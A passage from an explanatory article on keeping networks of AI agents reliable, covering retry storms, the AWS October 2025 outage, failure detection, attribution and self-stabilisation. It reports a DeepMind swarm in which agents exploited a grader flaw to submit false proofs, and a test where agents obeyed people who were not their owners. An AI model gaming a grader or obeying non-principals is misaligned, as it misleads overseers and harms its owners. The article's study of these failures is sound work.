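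Without retries, all three models tested recovered within 12 minutes of the surge. With retries, none of the calls made in those 12 minutes got an answer, even though the engine had more than enough capacity for them. After a smaller surge, which left only 54 seconds of work, all three models recovered despite the retries.

Cancelling a call when its client gives up did not by itself restore service in any run, and only 13–38% of the later calls got an answer. Each retry went to the back of a queue that took about 120 seconds to clear, and typically reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up again. In the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, 79–85% of the work on prompts went to calls that the engine later aborted.

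The experiments used artificial prompts, one version of vLLM and one retry policy. If clients waited ten minutes for a response, the same loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

### What the remedies cost

Exponential backoff roughly doubles a client's wait after each failed attempt, and a random variation keeps clients from retrying at the same time. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of systems that switch to another model provider when one fails, shows why both parts matter. Suppose 100 requests switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 a minute, and the 85 rejected requests are all retried every two seconds. The provider then receives 2,550 requests a minute in synchronised bursts. Random variation would break up the bursts, but the average wait would still have to grow to almost six minutes to reduce the rate to 15 a minute. Some clients would then keep waiting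 long after the provider had recovered.

In a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, giving first requests priority over retries also prevented the failure, without the long waits.

A retry budget limits retries to a fraction of first attempts, such as 10%. With 60 new requests per second, the server receives at most 66 attempts per second instead of 240. But a client that can't retry because of the budget may never get an answer.

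A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service after a certain number of failures, then lets a trial call through to see whether the service has recovered. This also blocks calls that would have succeeded. If a service fails on 30% of calls, stopping all calls makes the other 70% fail too.

Load shedding means rejecting some requests so the server can finish the rest. Operators used it in more than 55% of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. It works quickly, but someone has to decide which customers to turn away.

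Isolation gives each kind of work its own pool of resources, so a flood of one kind can't block the others. Suppose the ticket site reserves 40 database connections for payments and 60 for browsing. Payments continue even if browsing overloads its pool. But if 50 payments arrive while browsing is using only 20 connections, ten payments have to wait even though 40 connections are idle.

Zhang and Wang measured some of these costs on one of their models. Each control ran alongside unprotected runs with the same calls.

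| Control | Did service recover? | Calls from the surge that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Queue limit of 100 in the engine | Yes | 41% |
| Queue limit of 100 in front of the engine, newest calls first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Attaching each retry to the work already under way | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

Attaching retries to calls already in progress worked best for clients that need every answer, but it could fail when Zhang and Wang also had the engine cancel calls as soon as their clients left. The retries then had nothing to attach to, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed this.

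### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when two automated processes interfered with each other.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these lists into the directory, so updates continue if one copy fails.

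Before an Enactor starts to install a list, it checks once that the list is newer than the current one. That night, one Enactor made this check, then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and started a clean-up to delete very old ones. The first Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and the clean-up deleted the old list while it was in use. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the region.

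It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers restored them by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m. Repeating the age check at each write would have stopped the old list from being written.

The outage continued after the database, DynamoDB, recovered. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses manager programs that hold a lease on every physical machine. The managers need DynamoDB to keep these leases active, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When the database came back, the managers tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

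AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the managers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The delay had also created a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new servers. Health checks tested some servers before their settings had arrived, took working machines out of service when they failed, and returned them when they passed the next test. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, and its late results triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back.

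AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, can remove after failed health checks. It also plans to limit incoming work according to queue length. In its account, AWS does not attribute any part of the outage to learned agents. The outage is direct evidence about the kind of infrastructure such agents run on, but only an analogy for how the agents behave.

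### What learned agents add

When a tool call fails, a language-model agent may write a new plan instead of repeating the call. The new plan may need more calls than the old one, and the server can't easily recognise them as retries. A retry budget would then not count them, and there may be no earlier work for them to join. This follows from how the remedies work, but the experiments with vLLM did not test it, because their clients always sent the same prompt again.

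Replanning may also make the agent less accurate. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose error rate rises once a failed attempt is in its context. Suppose each attempt fails 20% of the time. If failures are independent, four attempts in a row all fail in 0.16% of cases. If the first failure raises the rate to 50% for the other three attempts, all four fail in 2.5% of cases, about 16 times as often.

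An agent must also decide whether a retry is safe. If a payment call times out, the customer may already have paid. An idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a client repeats a request, lets the server avoid charging twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly in all 40. The tasks were synthetic, but the results suggest that ordinary code, rather than the model, should handle the keys.

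Agents can also create helpers. If an overloaded agent splits its work among three helpers, and the helpers at each level do the same, there are nine helpers at the second level and 27 at the third, all sharing the same rate limit. This could sustain an overload, though that conclusion is based on an analogy with retries.

There is better evidence that similar models can crowd the same resource. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test with GPT-6 Luna, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A.

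This pattern takes four rounds, though the two servers could have finished everything in two. The agents finished sooner when they couldn't see the request counts. When they could see them, they corrected for a situation that had already passed, as in the waiting room.

Hiding the request counts can also make things worse. In another test, A had recovered from a failure, but an out-of-date report still listed it as unavailable. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74% of their deadlines when the counts were hidden and 20% when they could see them, because the counts showed that an agent had used A successfully.

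Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents numbers without saying what to do with them. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread the requests better than giving all of them the same one, and the groups completed more jobs.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides and rewarded those on the less crowded one. A single agent with the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a small and uncertain advantage over agents with a weaker one. When six agents used the stronger model, they did worse than the others because they tended to choose alike. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, since the agents rarely followed it. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but it is a reason to put the random part of a backoff in code instead of asking a model to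 act randomly.

The format of shared information can also determine whether agents synchronise. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, simulated 17 agents moving around a circle. GPT agents synchronised when they read a numerical summary of the others' positions, but not when they read a histogram listing how many agents were in each part of the circle. Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for how far each action moved an agent. The agents had no task to complete, so the experiment doesn't show whether synchronising would help or harm a working network. The results suggest that changing a status page or a model could make agents start to synchronise.

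### When steering made a system worse

The same kind of overcorrection may occur when agents rewrite their own instructions. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. One agent read clinical notes and decided whether they mentioned a symptom. Over seven rounds, other agents analysed its mistakes and rewrote its instructions. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers used 200 notes for the rewriting and another 200 to test the results.

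For brain fog, a symptom in 3% of the notes, the share of real cases that the system found in the test notes swung between 0% and 100% from round to round. The agents kept tightening the instructions to avoid false alarms, missing real cases, and then loosening the instructions again. In the two rounds when the system found no cases, it still classified 95–97% of the notes correctly, because almost none mentioned brain fog.

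Cagan and colleagues then added a guiding agent that redirected the system whenever a round brought no improvement. They compared this with a selector that let all seven rounds finish and picked the version that had done best on the first 200 notes. The scores below are F1 scores on the test notes. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Last round, no intervention | Guiding agent | Selector |
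|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guiding agent did worse than the selector on two symptoms and equally well on the third. The problem was overfitting, where instructions suit the notes used to write them but work poorly on others. For brain fog, the guided version scored 0.47 on the first 200 notes and zero on the second set. A summary on the hospital's website, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), attributes the worse results to stronger oscillations, but the paper reports that the guiding agent reduced the oscillations on the first 200 notes.

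The selector chose the first round's version for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds of self-correction added nothing to its results. For brain fog, the second round's version would have scored 0.44 on the test notes, but the selector could not have determined this from the first set.

The evidence against active intervention is limited. At 3%, each set had only about six notes with brain fog, so a single note could change the share of cases found by 17 percentage points. The study used one system with one fairly old model, and did not measure a correction strength or a delay, so the resemblance to the swings in the waiting room is only an analogy. But the selector's approach is easy to copy. If the ticket agents rewrite their own instructions, they can keep every version and compare them on cases not used in the rewriting.

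## How can a network find a faulty member and exclude it?

The ticket agents can go back to an older version of C's instructions only if they know that C is at fault. Even a crash is hard for other members to recognise, because a silent member may just be slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility proof depends on this uncertainty.

### Guessing who has crashed

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), worked out how good members' guesses about crashes must be for agreement to be possible. A failure detector is a component that gives each member a list of the others it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may change. Completeness means that every crashed member eventually appears on every working member's list and stays there. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and its strictest form allows none. A useful detector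 needs both properties, because it could be complete just by always suspecting everyone, or accurate just by never suspecting anyone.

Chandra and Toueg proved that a group can reach a decision using a complete detector with very little accuracy, as long as fewer than half the members crash. From some moment on, there must be at least one working member that no working member suspects. Until then, the lists of suspects can be wrong about everybody. In their protocol, members take turns as coordinator, and the others give up on a coordinator they suspect. Once the unsuspected member gets its turn, nobody gives up on it and the group decides. Wrong lists can delay the decision but can't make two members decide differently.

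Engineers usually build failure detectors from heartbeats, short messages that each member sends at regular intervals. Suppose A suspects B after 30 seconds of silence, and doubles this limit each time B turns out to be alive. If B sometimes goes quiet for ten minutes, A will wrongly suspect it up to five times, after which the limit is 16 minutes. A then stops wrongly suspecting B, but needs 16 minutes to notice a real crash.

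If B is a learned agent, heartbeats sent by ordinary code on its server will keep arriving even while its model repeats the same failed step. If the model itself has to reply, other members may mistake a slow model for a dead one.

### Repair now or wait?

Once A suspects B, it can correct the fault, for example by giving B's work to another member, or tolerate the silence and wait. *Self-Healing Dilemmas in Distributed Systems* (Nikolić, Jubatyrov and Pournaras, 2021) examines this choice, which has four possible outcomes. Repairing a dead member and leaving a live one alone are harmless, but repairing a live member and leaving a dead one in place are mistakes.

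Waiting is better than starting a repair if the member would be back before the repair could finish. Suppose A waits three minutes before it acts, and moving B's work takes another five. If B restarts after six minutes and A notices a minute later, continuing to wait restores normal operation after seven minutes instead of eight, without moving any work. A can't know in advance when B will restart, so it has to choose a waiting time that works well on average.

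Nikolić and colleagues tested how long to wait before treating a silent node as failed, using a prototype network of 3,000 nodes. Each node held the electricity use of one Irish household and tried to keep a running total for all the households. A helper program on another node watched each node and, after hearing nothing for a set time, had the others subtract that household from their totals. A false alarm therefore removed a working node's household from the totals, while a missed fault left a failed node's household in them. The experiment combined eight failure rates, three patterns of failure over time and 29 waiting times, for a total of 696 settings.

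| Share of nodes that failed | Waiting time with the lowest predicted cost | Extra error if nobody corrected anything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144–181 seconds | 4% |
| 50% | 94–113 seconds | 35% |
| 80% | 63 seconds | 35% |

The extra error is measured against a network that used the waiting time in the middle column. With a waiting time of only 25 seconds, correction did worse than no correction, whatever the failure rate or pattern.

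The best waiting time was longer when failures were rarer, probably because most alarms are then false. Suppose a test catches 95% of dead nodes and wrongly flags 5% of live ones. If 2 of 100 nodes are dead, it flags about 2 dead nodes and 5 live ones. If 50 are dead, it flags about 48 dead nodes and 2 or 3 live ones.

On average, repairing healthy nodes also did more harm than missing dead ones. This result depends on how Nikolić and colleagues measured harm. They used the share of the possible time that a pair of nodes spent in the wrong state, which treats a minute of either mistake as equally bad. On the ticket site, a server that stays up and sells the wrong seats may do far more harm than one that is needlessly offline. The faulty nodes in the experiment also only stopped working and never sent false information.

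### Proof that a member told two stories

A lying member can send perfect heartbeats. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel designed *PeerReview* (2007) to expose such members with evidence that anyone can check. It works in four steps:

1. Log: Each member records every message it sends or receives, in order. Each entry has a fingerprint computed from its content and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes all the later ones.
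2. Sign: With every message, the sender includes a signed statement of the entry's number and fingerprint.
3. Collect: Receivers pass these statements to the sender's witnesses, a few other members whose job is to audit it.
4. Audit: The witnesses fetch the log, compare it with the signed statements, and feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the member's program. The copy should produce the same messages.

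Suppose F tells A that a change passed its tests and tells D that it failed. If F records each message as entry 212 in a different version of its log, its witnesses will hold two signed fingerprints for the same entry, which proves that F keeps two logs. If F records both messages in one log, as entries 212 and 213, the reference program will show that a correct member wouldn't have sent both.

F may also refuse to hand over its log. This doesn't prove a fault, since F might just be slow, but the witnesses can pass their request on to the other members, who then suspect F until it answers. PeerReview guarantees that nobody can produce valid proof against a correct member. It also guarantees that every member whose fault affects a correct one is eventually exposed or permanently suspected, provided the faulty member has at least one correct witness and messages eventually get through. But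 the audit happens after the lie, so PeerReview can't prevent the damage as a PBFT quorum can.

The replay in step 4 works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. Language models' output is often partly random, and the witnesses may not have access to F's model. Designers could treat the model's answers as recorded inputs. The audit would then check the code around the model but not the answers themselves.

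Even a perfect replay wouldn't expose an honest misjudgement. C's log would show that it read the outdated line about local time, reasoned from it and voted for the change. Every signature would be valid, and a replay with the same model would give the same vote. To prove C wrong, the witnesses would need a reference for the right answer, and if they had one, the agents wouldn't need to vote. The log becomes useful once someone notices the wrong times, because they can use it to trace the error to the outdated line.

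Someone therefore has to judge the matter again from the original evidence. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 arithmetic problems, with agents working in sequence and a wrong number inserted at the first stage. An inspector that could see the original problem improved accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one that saw only the other agents' messages. With two of the four models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. This comparison was exploratory, and an inspector that can see an arithmetic problem can solve it without checking the other agents' work. None of the agent teams tested reliably beat a single call to the model.

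### Which agent caused the failure?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can find the cause of a team's failure by reading its log. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 teams. For each failure, experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This took three people about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15–30% of their first judgements.

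GPT-4o was best at identifying the faulty agent when it read the whole log at once, and best at finding the faulty step when it read one entry at a time. Random guessing would have found the agent in about 21% of cases and the step in about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model specifically for this task. They made some of the training data by corrupting one step in successful runs, and the rest by having another model correct failed runs one step at a time until a rerun succeeded. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler classifier, which learns from words and word fragments which log entry is most likely to be decisive.

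| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best reading method for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer | Who&When, hand-built team | 64–69% | 21% |
| AgenTracer | Who&When, generated teams | 64–70% | 37–43% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 85% | 91% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, natural errors | not reported | 27% |

The generated teams have logs of at most ten steps, which makes the faulty step easier to find. The gap between agent and step accuracy in Who&When also results partly from how methods are scored. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent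 Systems* (2026) still showed the gap in October 2026.

RecordRoute's 91% is weak evidence of how well a network can find its own faults. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers created each failure in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept only cases where this changed the outcome. Such errors may have a recognisable style. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, so that the classifier could hardly tell what a log was about, it still found the faulty step 87% of the time. When they tested it on software frameworks that were missing from its training data, it found 49.0% of the inserted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

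The 27% comes from the 218 failures in TraceElephant, the benchmark that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced. It was the best result in the comparison, but an untrained open-weight model reached 24%, and Duan and colleagues didn't test any leading model. On another set of natural failures, RecordRoute's top three candidates included the correct step 78% of the time, which would at least give a reviewer a short list to check.

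Some failures have no single cause. C wrote the wrong times, D's test missed them, and someone left the outdated line in C's instructions. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such cases are normal, and compares models' answers with several experts' views instead of one official label. By this measure, models did well when they answered the same question several times.

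A single attribution is a poor reason to exclude an agent. If the ticket agents evicted whichever agent AgenTracer named, they would evict the wrong one about a third of the time. A longer record is more informative. Suppose C causes 40% of failures and each of the other six agents causes 10%. A tracer that is right 70% of the time, and otherwise blames one of the remaining six at random, would name C in 31% of failures and each of the others in 11.5%. After 100 failures, C would stand out clearly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the hand-built team from Who&When, where all three of their reading methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. But if a tracer tended to blame the agent that writes the most, for example, it would also build up a convincing record against the wrong member.

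### When agents report one another

Members may notice misconduct without special tools. Clark (2026, *Import AI 472*) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems (*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*). The agents could message one another, post on a public board and read every accepted solution in a shared library. They had instructions not to cheat and a warning that cheats would get no credit.

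After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems correctly. One agent then found a way to exploit a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The exploit spread through the library and messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Hesitated, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and reported or protested | 24% |
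| Never noticed | 62% |

The agents that hesitated had seen false proofs enter the library, so the warning in their instructions looked like a bluff. Each accepted proof also removed a problem from the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems they had already worked on.

More agents objected than cheated. The objectors warned others, filed bug reports and suggested repairs, and one announced a boycott. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody monitored the reports and the agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it or penalise the agent that submitted it.

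A right to vote might not have been enough either. A PBFT-style quorum for 100 members is 67, so the 24 objectors would have had to persuade 43 of the 62 agents that hadn't noticed anything, within 27 minutes. The objectors had one advantage over the ticket agents in their dispute about C's change, because any agent could open a false proof and see that it was false. This case study covered one swarm whose agents all shared a model, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

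### Voting a member out

The members have to agree on an eviction as they do on any other decision. If A and B believe that F has been removed while the others still count it, the two groups will disagree about which votes make a quorum. The seven ticket agents can avoid this by treating "remove F" as a numbered request that needs five votes. Two liars can't evict anyone without the support of three honest agents. But if F and G are both faulty and protect each other, all five honest agents have to vote against F, so one slow agent can keep F in the network.

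Evicting the wrong member weakens the network. Suppose F and G are the liars, but the agents remove B, which is honest. Six members remain, four of them honest. If the quorum stays at five, F and G can block every decision by staying silent. If the quorum drops to four, two quorums may have only F and G in common, so conflicting changes can both pass.

Two contradictory statements signed by the same member are safe grounds for evicting it, because every member can verify the signatures and nobody can forge them. Disagreement with the majority is much weaker evidence. If A, C, D, E and G all believe that the site uses local time, B's repeated objections look like a fault, and those five have enough votes to remove B, even though B is the only agent that asked the theatre.

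Milder measures do less harm when they are mistaken. The agents could suspend C's vote on questions involving dates and let it keep voting on payments, where it is the best of the seven. They could restore its vote on dates once it passes a set of test cases. DeepMind's researchers similarly recommend penalties that increase in steps, along with a way to settle disputes.

Reputation systems make such adjustments continuously. They score each member on its past work and give more influence to members with high scores. A patient attacker can earn a good score on small tasks and then use it to make one harmful change. Members can also raise their accomplices' scores by praising them. Even without an attacker, a score earned on one kind of task may not apply to another, as C's record on payments shows.

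A network can discourage false votes by requiring each member to put up a deposit, which it loses if the others prove that it voted falsely. Suppose a false vote earns an agent €100, and the others manage to prove one false vote in five. The deposit must then be more than €500, since 0.2 × €500 = €100. Ethereum's validators put up deposits for a similar reason. But if the network wrongly punishes one honest vote in a hundred, honest agents with a €500 deposit lose €5 per vote on average.

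Deposits also don't deter an epistemic fault, because C believes its vote is right. They could even make such faults worse. If agents lose money whenever the majority disagrees with them, the safest strategy is to predict the majority's vote and copy it. B would then have a reason to keep quiet about the theatre's calendar.

### Returning under another name

An evicted agent may come back as a newcomer with a clean record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when members can freely take new names, a community can hardly do better than to distrust all newcomers until they have proved themselves. This also holds back honest newcomers. On the ticket site, a replacement for F might have to work for a month without a vote, leaving the site one reliable reviewer short during that time.

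An attacker can also use many names at once. Douceur called this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed why members can't reliably prevent it by themselves. Suppose A sets every applicant a puzzle that takes the weakest honest member a minute to solve. An attacker with 30 times as much computing power can solve 30 puzzles in that minute and join under 30 names. A must also test all applicants at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and join under any number of names.

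If members instead accepted anyone for whom, say, three existing members vouched, three false members could admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate their tests. If ten false names joined the seven ticket agents, the network would have 17 members but could tolerate only five liars.

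Learned agents make false identities a bigger problem, because one person can start a hundred agents in an afternoon. Current identity schemes solve parts of this problem. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a signed card with its name, skills and address. The signature lets others recognise the same key holder next time, but anyone can create another key. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain from the same year, adds public registers for identities, feedback and the results of checks. The proposal acknowledges that false identities can still inflate an agent's reputation, and leaves it to others to decide whose feedback to trust.

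Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a stronger check in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, gives each person one credential, which proves that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. A network could then admit one agent per credential. This requires the central authority that Douceur thought necessary, but only for admission. The check fails if people lend or sell their credentials.

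An agent also has to act on what it knows about identities. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Some agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners. Persuasion would be less likely to work against code that checks the sender's signature before the model reads a message.

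Even a perfect register of owners would not show how independently their agents judge. Seven certified owners may all use the same model. If C's fault lies in that model, replacing C with an eighth owner's agent that also uses it brings the fault back, even though the new owner is genuine. The register would also need to list each agent's model and version, as the one in Semantic Quorum Assurance does for model families, and the other members usually have to trust what the owner reports.

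## How can a network return to a correct state after damage?

Removing C's vote on dates doesn't fix the errors C has already caused. Customers hold tickets with wrong times, D's test still checks for local time, and E's documentation repeats the claim. A faulty update could do more damage by corrupting every agent's records at once, leaving no reliable copy for the agents to restore from.

### Recovery from any starting state

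Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked whether a network can recover from a wrong state when each member sees only its neighbours. In all the designs he knew, the network could stay in such a state forever. He called a system self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order its members move in.

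A proof that a network recovers from damage has two parts, which *Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (2021) calls the convergence proof and the closure proof. The first shows that the system reaches a legitimate state from any starting state, and the second shows that it then stays legitimate. The cause of the damage doesn't matter, because whatever state a power cut, a bug or an operator's mistake leaves the system in counts as a starting state.

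### Four servers and one token

Suppose four of the ticket servers, A to D, have to restart regularly, but only one at a time. They take turns in a ring, and a server may restart only when it has a token. The token isn't a message that could get lost. Each server keeps a number from 0 to 3 and compares it with the number of the server before it. (The server before A is D.) Dijkstra's rules are:

- A has a token if its number equals D's. After restarting, it adds 1 to its number, or goes from 3 back to 0.
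- B, C and D each have a token if their number differs from the one before. After restarting, they copy that number.

If all four numbers are 2, only A has a token. A changes its number to 3, which gives B the token, and so on around the ring.

Now suppose a fault leaves the numbers at 2, 0, 3, 1. B, C and D all have tokens, so three of the four servers may restart at the same time. The table shows one possible order of moves.

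| Move | A, B, C, D | Servers with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 0, 3, 1 | B, C, D |
| D copies C | 2, 0, 3, 3 | B, C |
| C copies B | 2, 0, 0, 3 | B, D |
| B copies A | 2, 2, 0, 3 | C, D |
| D copies C | 2, 2, 0, 0 | C |
| C copies B | 2, 2, 2, 0 | D |
| D copies C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | A |
| A adds 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | B |

One token remains after four moves here, and other orders need only two or three.

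The ring always has at least one token. If B, C and D have none, all four numbers are equal, so A has one. A move uses up the server's token and can create a new one only at the next server, so the number of tokens never rises. So once the ring has exactly one token, it always will, which proves closure.

B, C and D only copy, so new numbers enter the ring only through A. Those three servers hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so A either already has a number that none of them holds, like the 2 in the example, or eventually reaches one. A then can't move until D has the same number, which can happen only after B and C have copied it. At that point all four servers have the same number and only A has a token, so the ring has converged.

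*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) proves that if there is one more number available than there are servers, recovery takes at most 22 moves for four servers and 14,950 for a hundred.

A needs its own rule. If it copied D as the others copy their neighbours, no machine would have a token when all four numbers were equal, and the ring would stop. Dijkstra said the crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical. But A still reads only D's number and sends no commands, so the ring remains decentralised.

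### What self-stabilisation leaves out

The ring may behave incorrectly while it recovers. In the first row of the table, three servers could restart together, leaving only one for customers. *Making local algorithms efficiently self-stabilizing in arbitrary asynchronous environments* (2023) describes this unsafe period as the trade-off for using a method that can handle any temporary fault.

*Towards a Universal Approach for Monotonic Searchability in Self-Stabilizing Overlay Networks* (2016) lists several variants of self-stabilization with stronger guarantees. One is safe convergence, in which the system quickly reaches a state that is safe but not yet fully correct, and stays safe while it finishes recovering. This guarantee holds only if nothing outside the system disturbs it during recovery.

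Members also can't tell when recovery is complete. Suppose D has the number 3 and sees that C has 0. The full state could be 2, 2, 0, 3, where C also has a token, or 0, 0, 0, 3, where D has the only one. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) points out that members of a self-stabilising system can therefore never stop communicating. If they could, a fault might leave them all stopped with the wrong numbers, and none would correct them.

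The guarantee also assumes that the program is intact. The ring can recover from any wrong numbers in memory, but it may never recover if a fault changes B's rule.

### When some members keep lying

Dijkstra's ring assumes that every server follows the rules once the fault has passed. Recovery is harder if F and G keep sending false messages. Ordinary Byzantine protocols don't solve this problem, because they assume that honest members start in a consistent state. After a faulty update, for example, B's memory might contain five commit messages for request 58 that no server sent, and B would execute the request.

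Daliot and Dolev (2009) explain in *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Agreement* that clearing the memory once isn't enough, because no member knows when the network has started working properly again and false messages could still arrive afterwards. In their protocol, members continually erase messages above a certain age, so false ones eventually disappear. Once messages again arrive within a known time limit, the protocol reaches agreement from any starting state, provided that fewer than a third of the members are faulty (the usual n ≥ 3f + 1). A repaired member counts as correct only after it has behaved properly for long enough to discard its old messages and hear from the others.

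Temporary faults may also keep happening. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for servers that run identical copies of a program. It tolerates just under a third of the servers lying and, in addition, just under a sixth having their memory corrupted during each agreement. With 30 servers, that means nine that lie and four with corrupted memory. But all servers have to work in synchronised rounds, and the program must always produce the same result from the same input.

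The speed of repair affects how many faults a network can tolerate, because a member under repair can't contribute to a quorum. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (2026) makes this argument for members that keep a shared count. Suppose each of 300 members has a 3% chance of a temporary fault in every round. If repairs take 99 rounds, about 285 members will be out of action at any time. If they take five rounds, about 42 will be, well below the 99 that the network can tolerate at once.

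Liars may also disturb members far away from them. According to *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization* (Dubois, Masuzawa and Tixeuil, 2010), a network can confine this disturbance to a fixed distance only for local tasks, such as choosing a restart hour that differs from the neighbours' hours, and not for global tasks, such as linking all members into one tree.

For a tree with a fixed root, Dubois and colleagues instead limit how often liars can disturb the honest members. The limit is f × Δᵈ, where f is the number of liars, Δ is the largest number of links any member has, and d is the number of hops across the honest part of the network. Two liars in a network with Δ = 4 and d = 2 can cause at most 32 disturbances. With d = 10, the limit is about two million, so the guarantee is weak when d is large.

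### Restart, roll back or compensate

Most engineers use simpler methods with weaker guarantees. One is the supervision tree, best known from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. A supervisor starts several worker programs and restarts any that crash, sometimes together with the workers that depend on them. If a worker crashes too often within a set time, the supervisor shuts down, and its own supervisor handles the failure.

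Restarting works well when a crash needs a rare combination of events that probably won't recur. It doesn't help with C, which never crashes. A tree is also a hierarchy, although the ticket agents could avoid having one if each watched the next in a ring. They would also have to space out their restarts to avoid overloading the site.

Another method is to save the system's state at regular checkpoints and roll back to an earlier one after a fault. The checkpoint has to be older than the error. If C has been wrongly assuming local time for three weeks, last night's checkpoint contains the same error. Rolling back one member can also force others to roll back. If C returns to Monday's checkpoint, D may still hold a message that C sent on Tuesday but no longer has a record of. D then has to roll back too, as does everyone who relied on D. Unless members coordinate their checkpoints, this can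 take the whole network back to its starting point.

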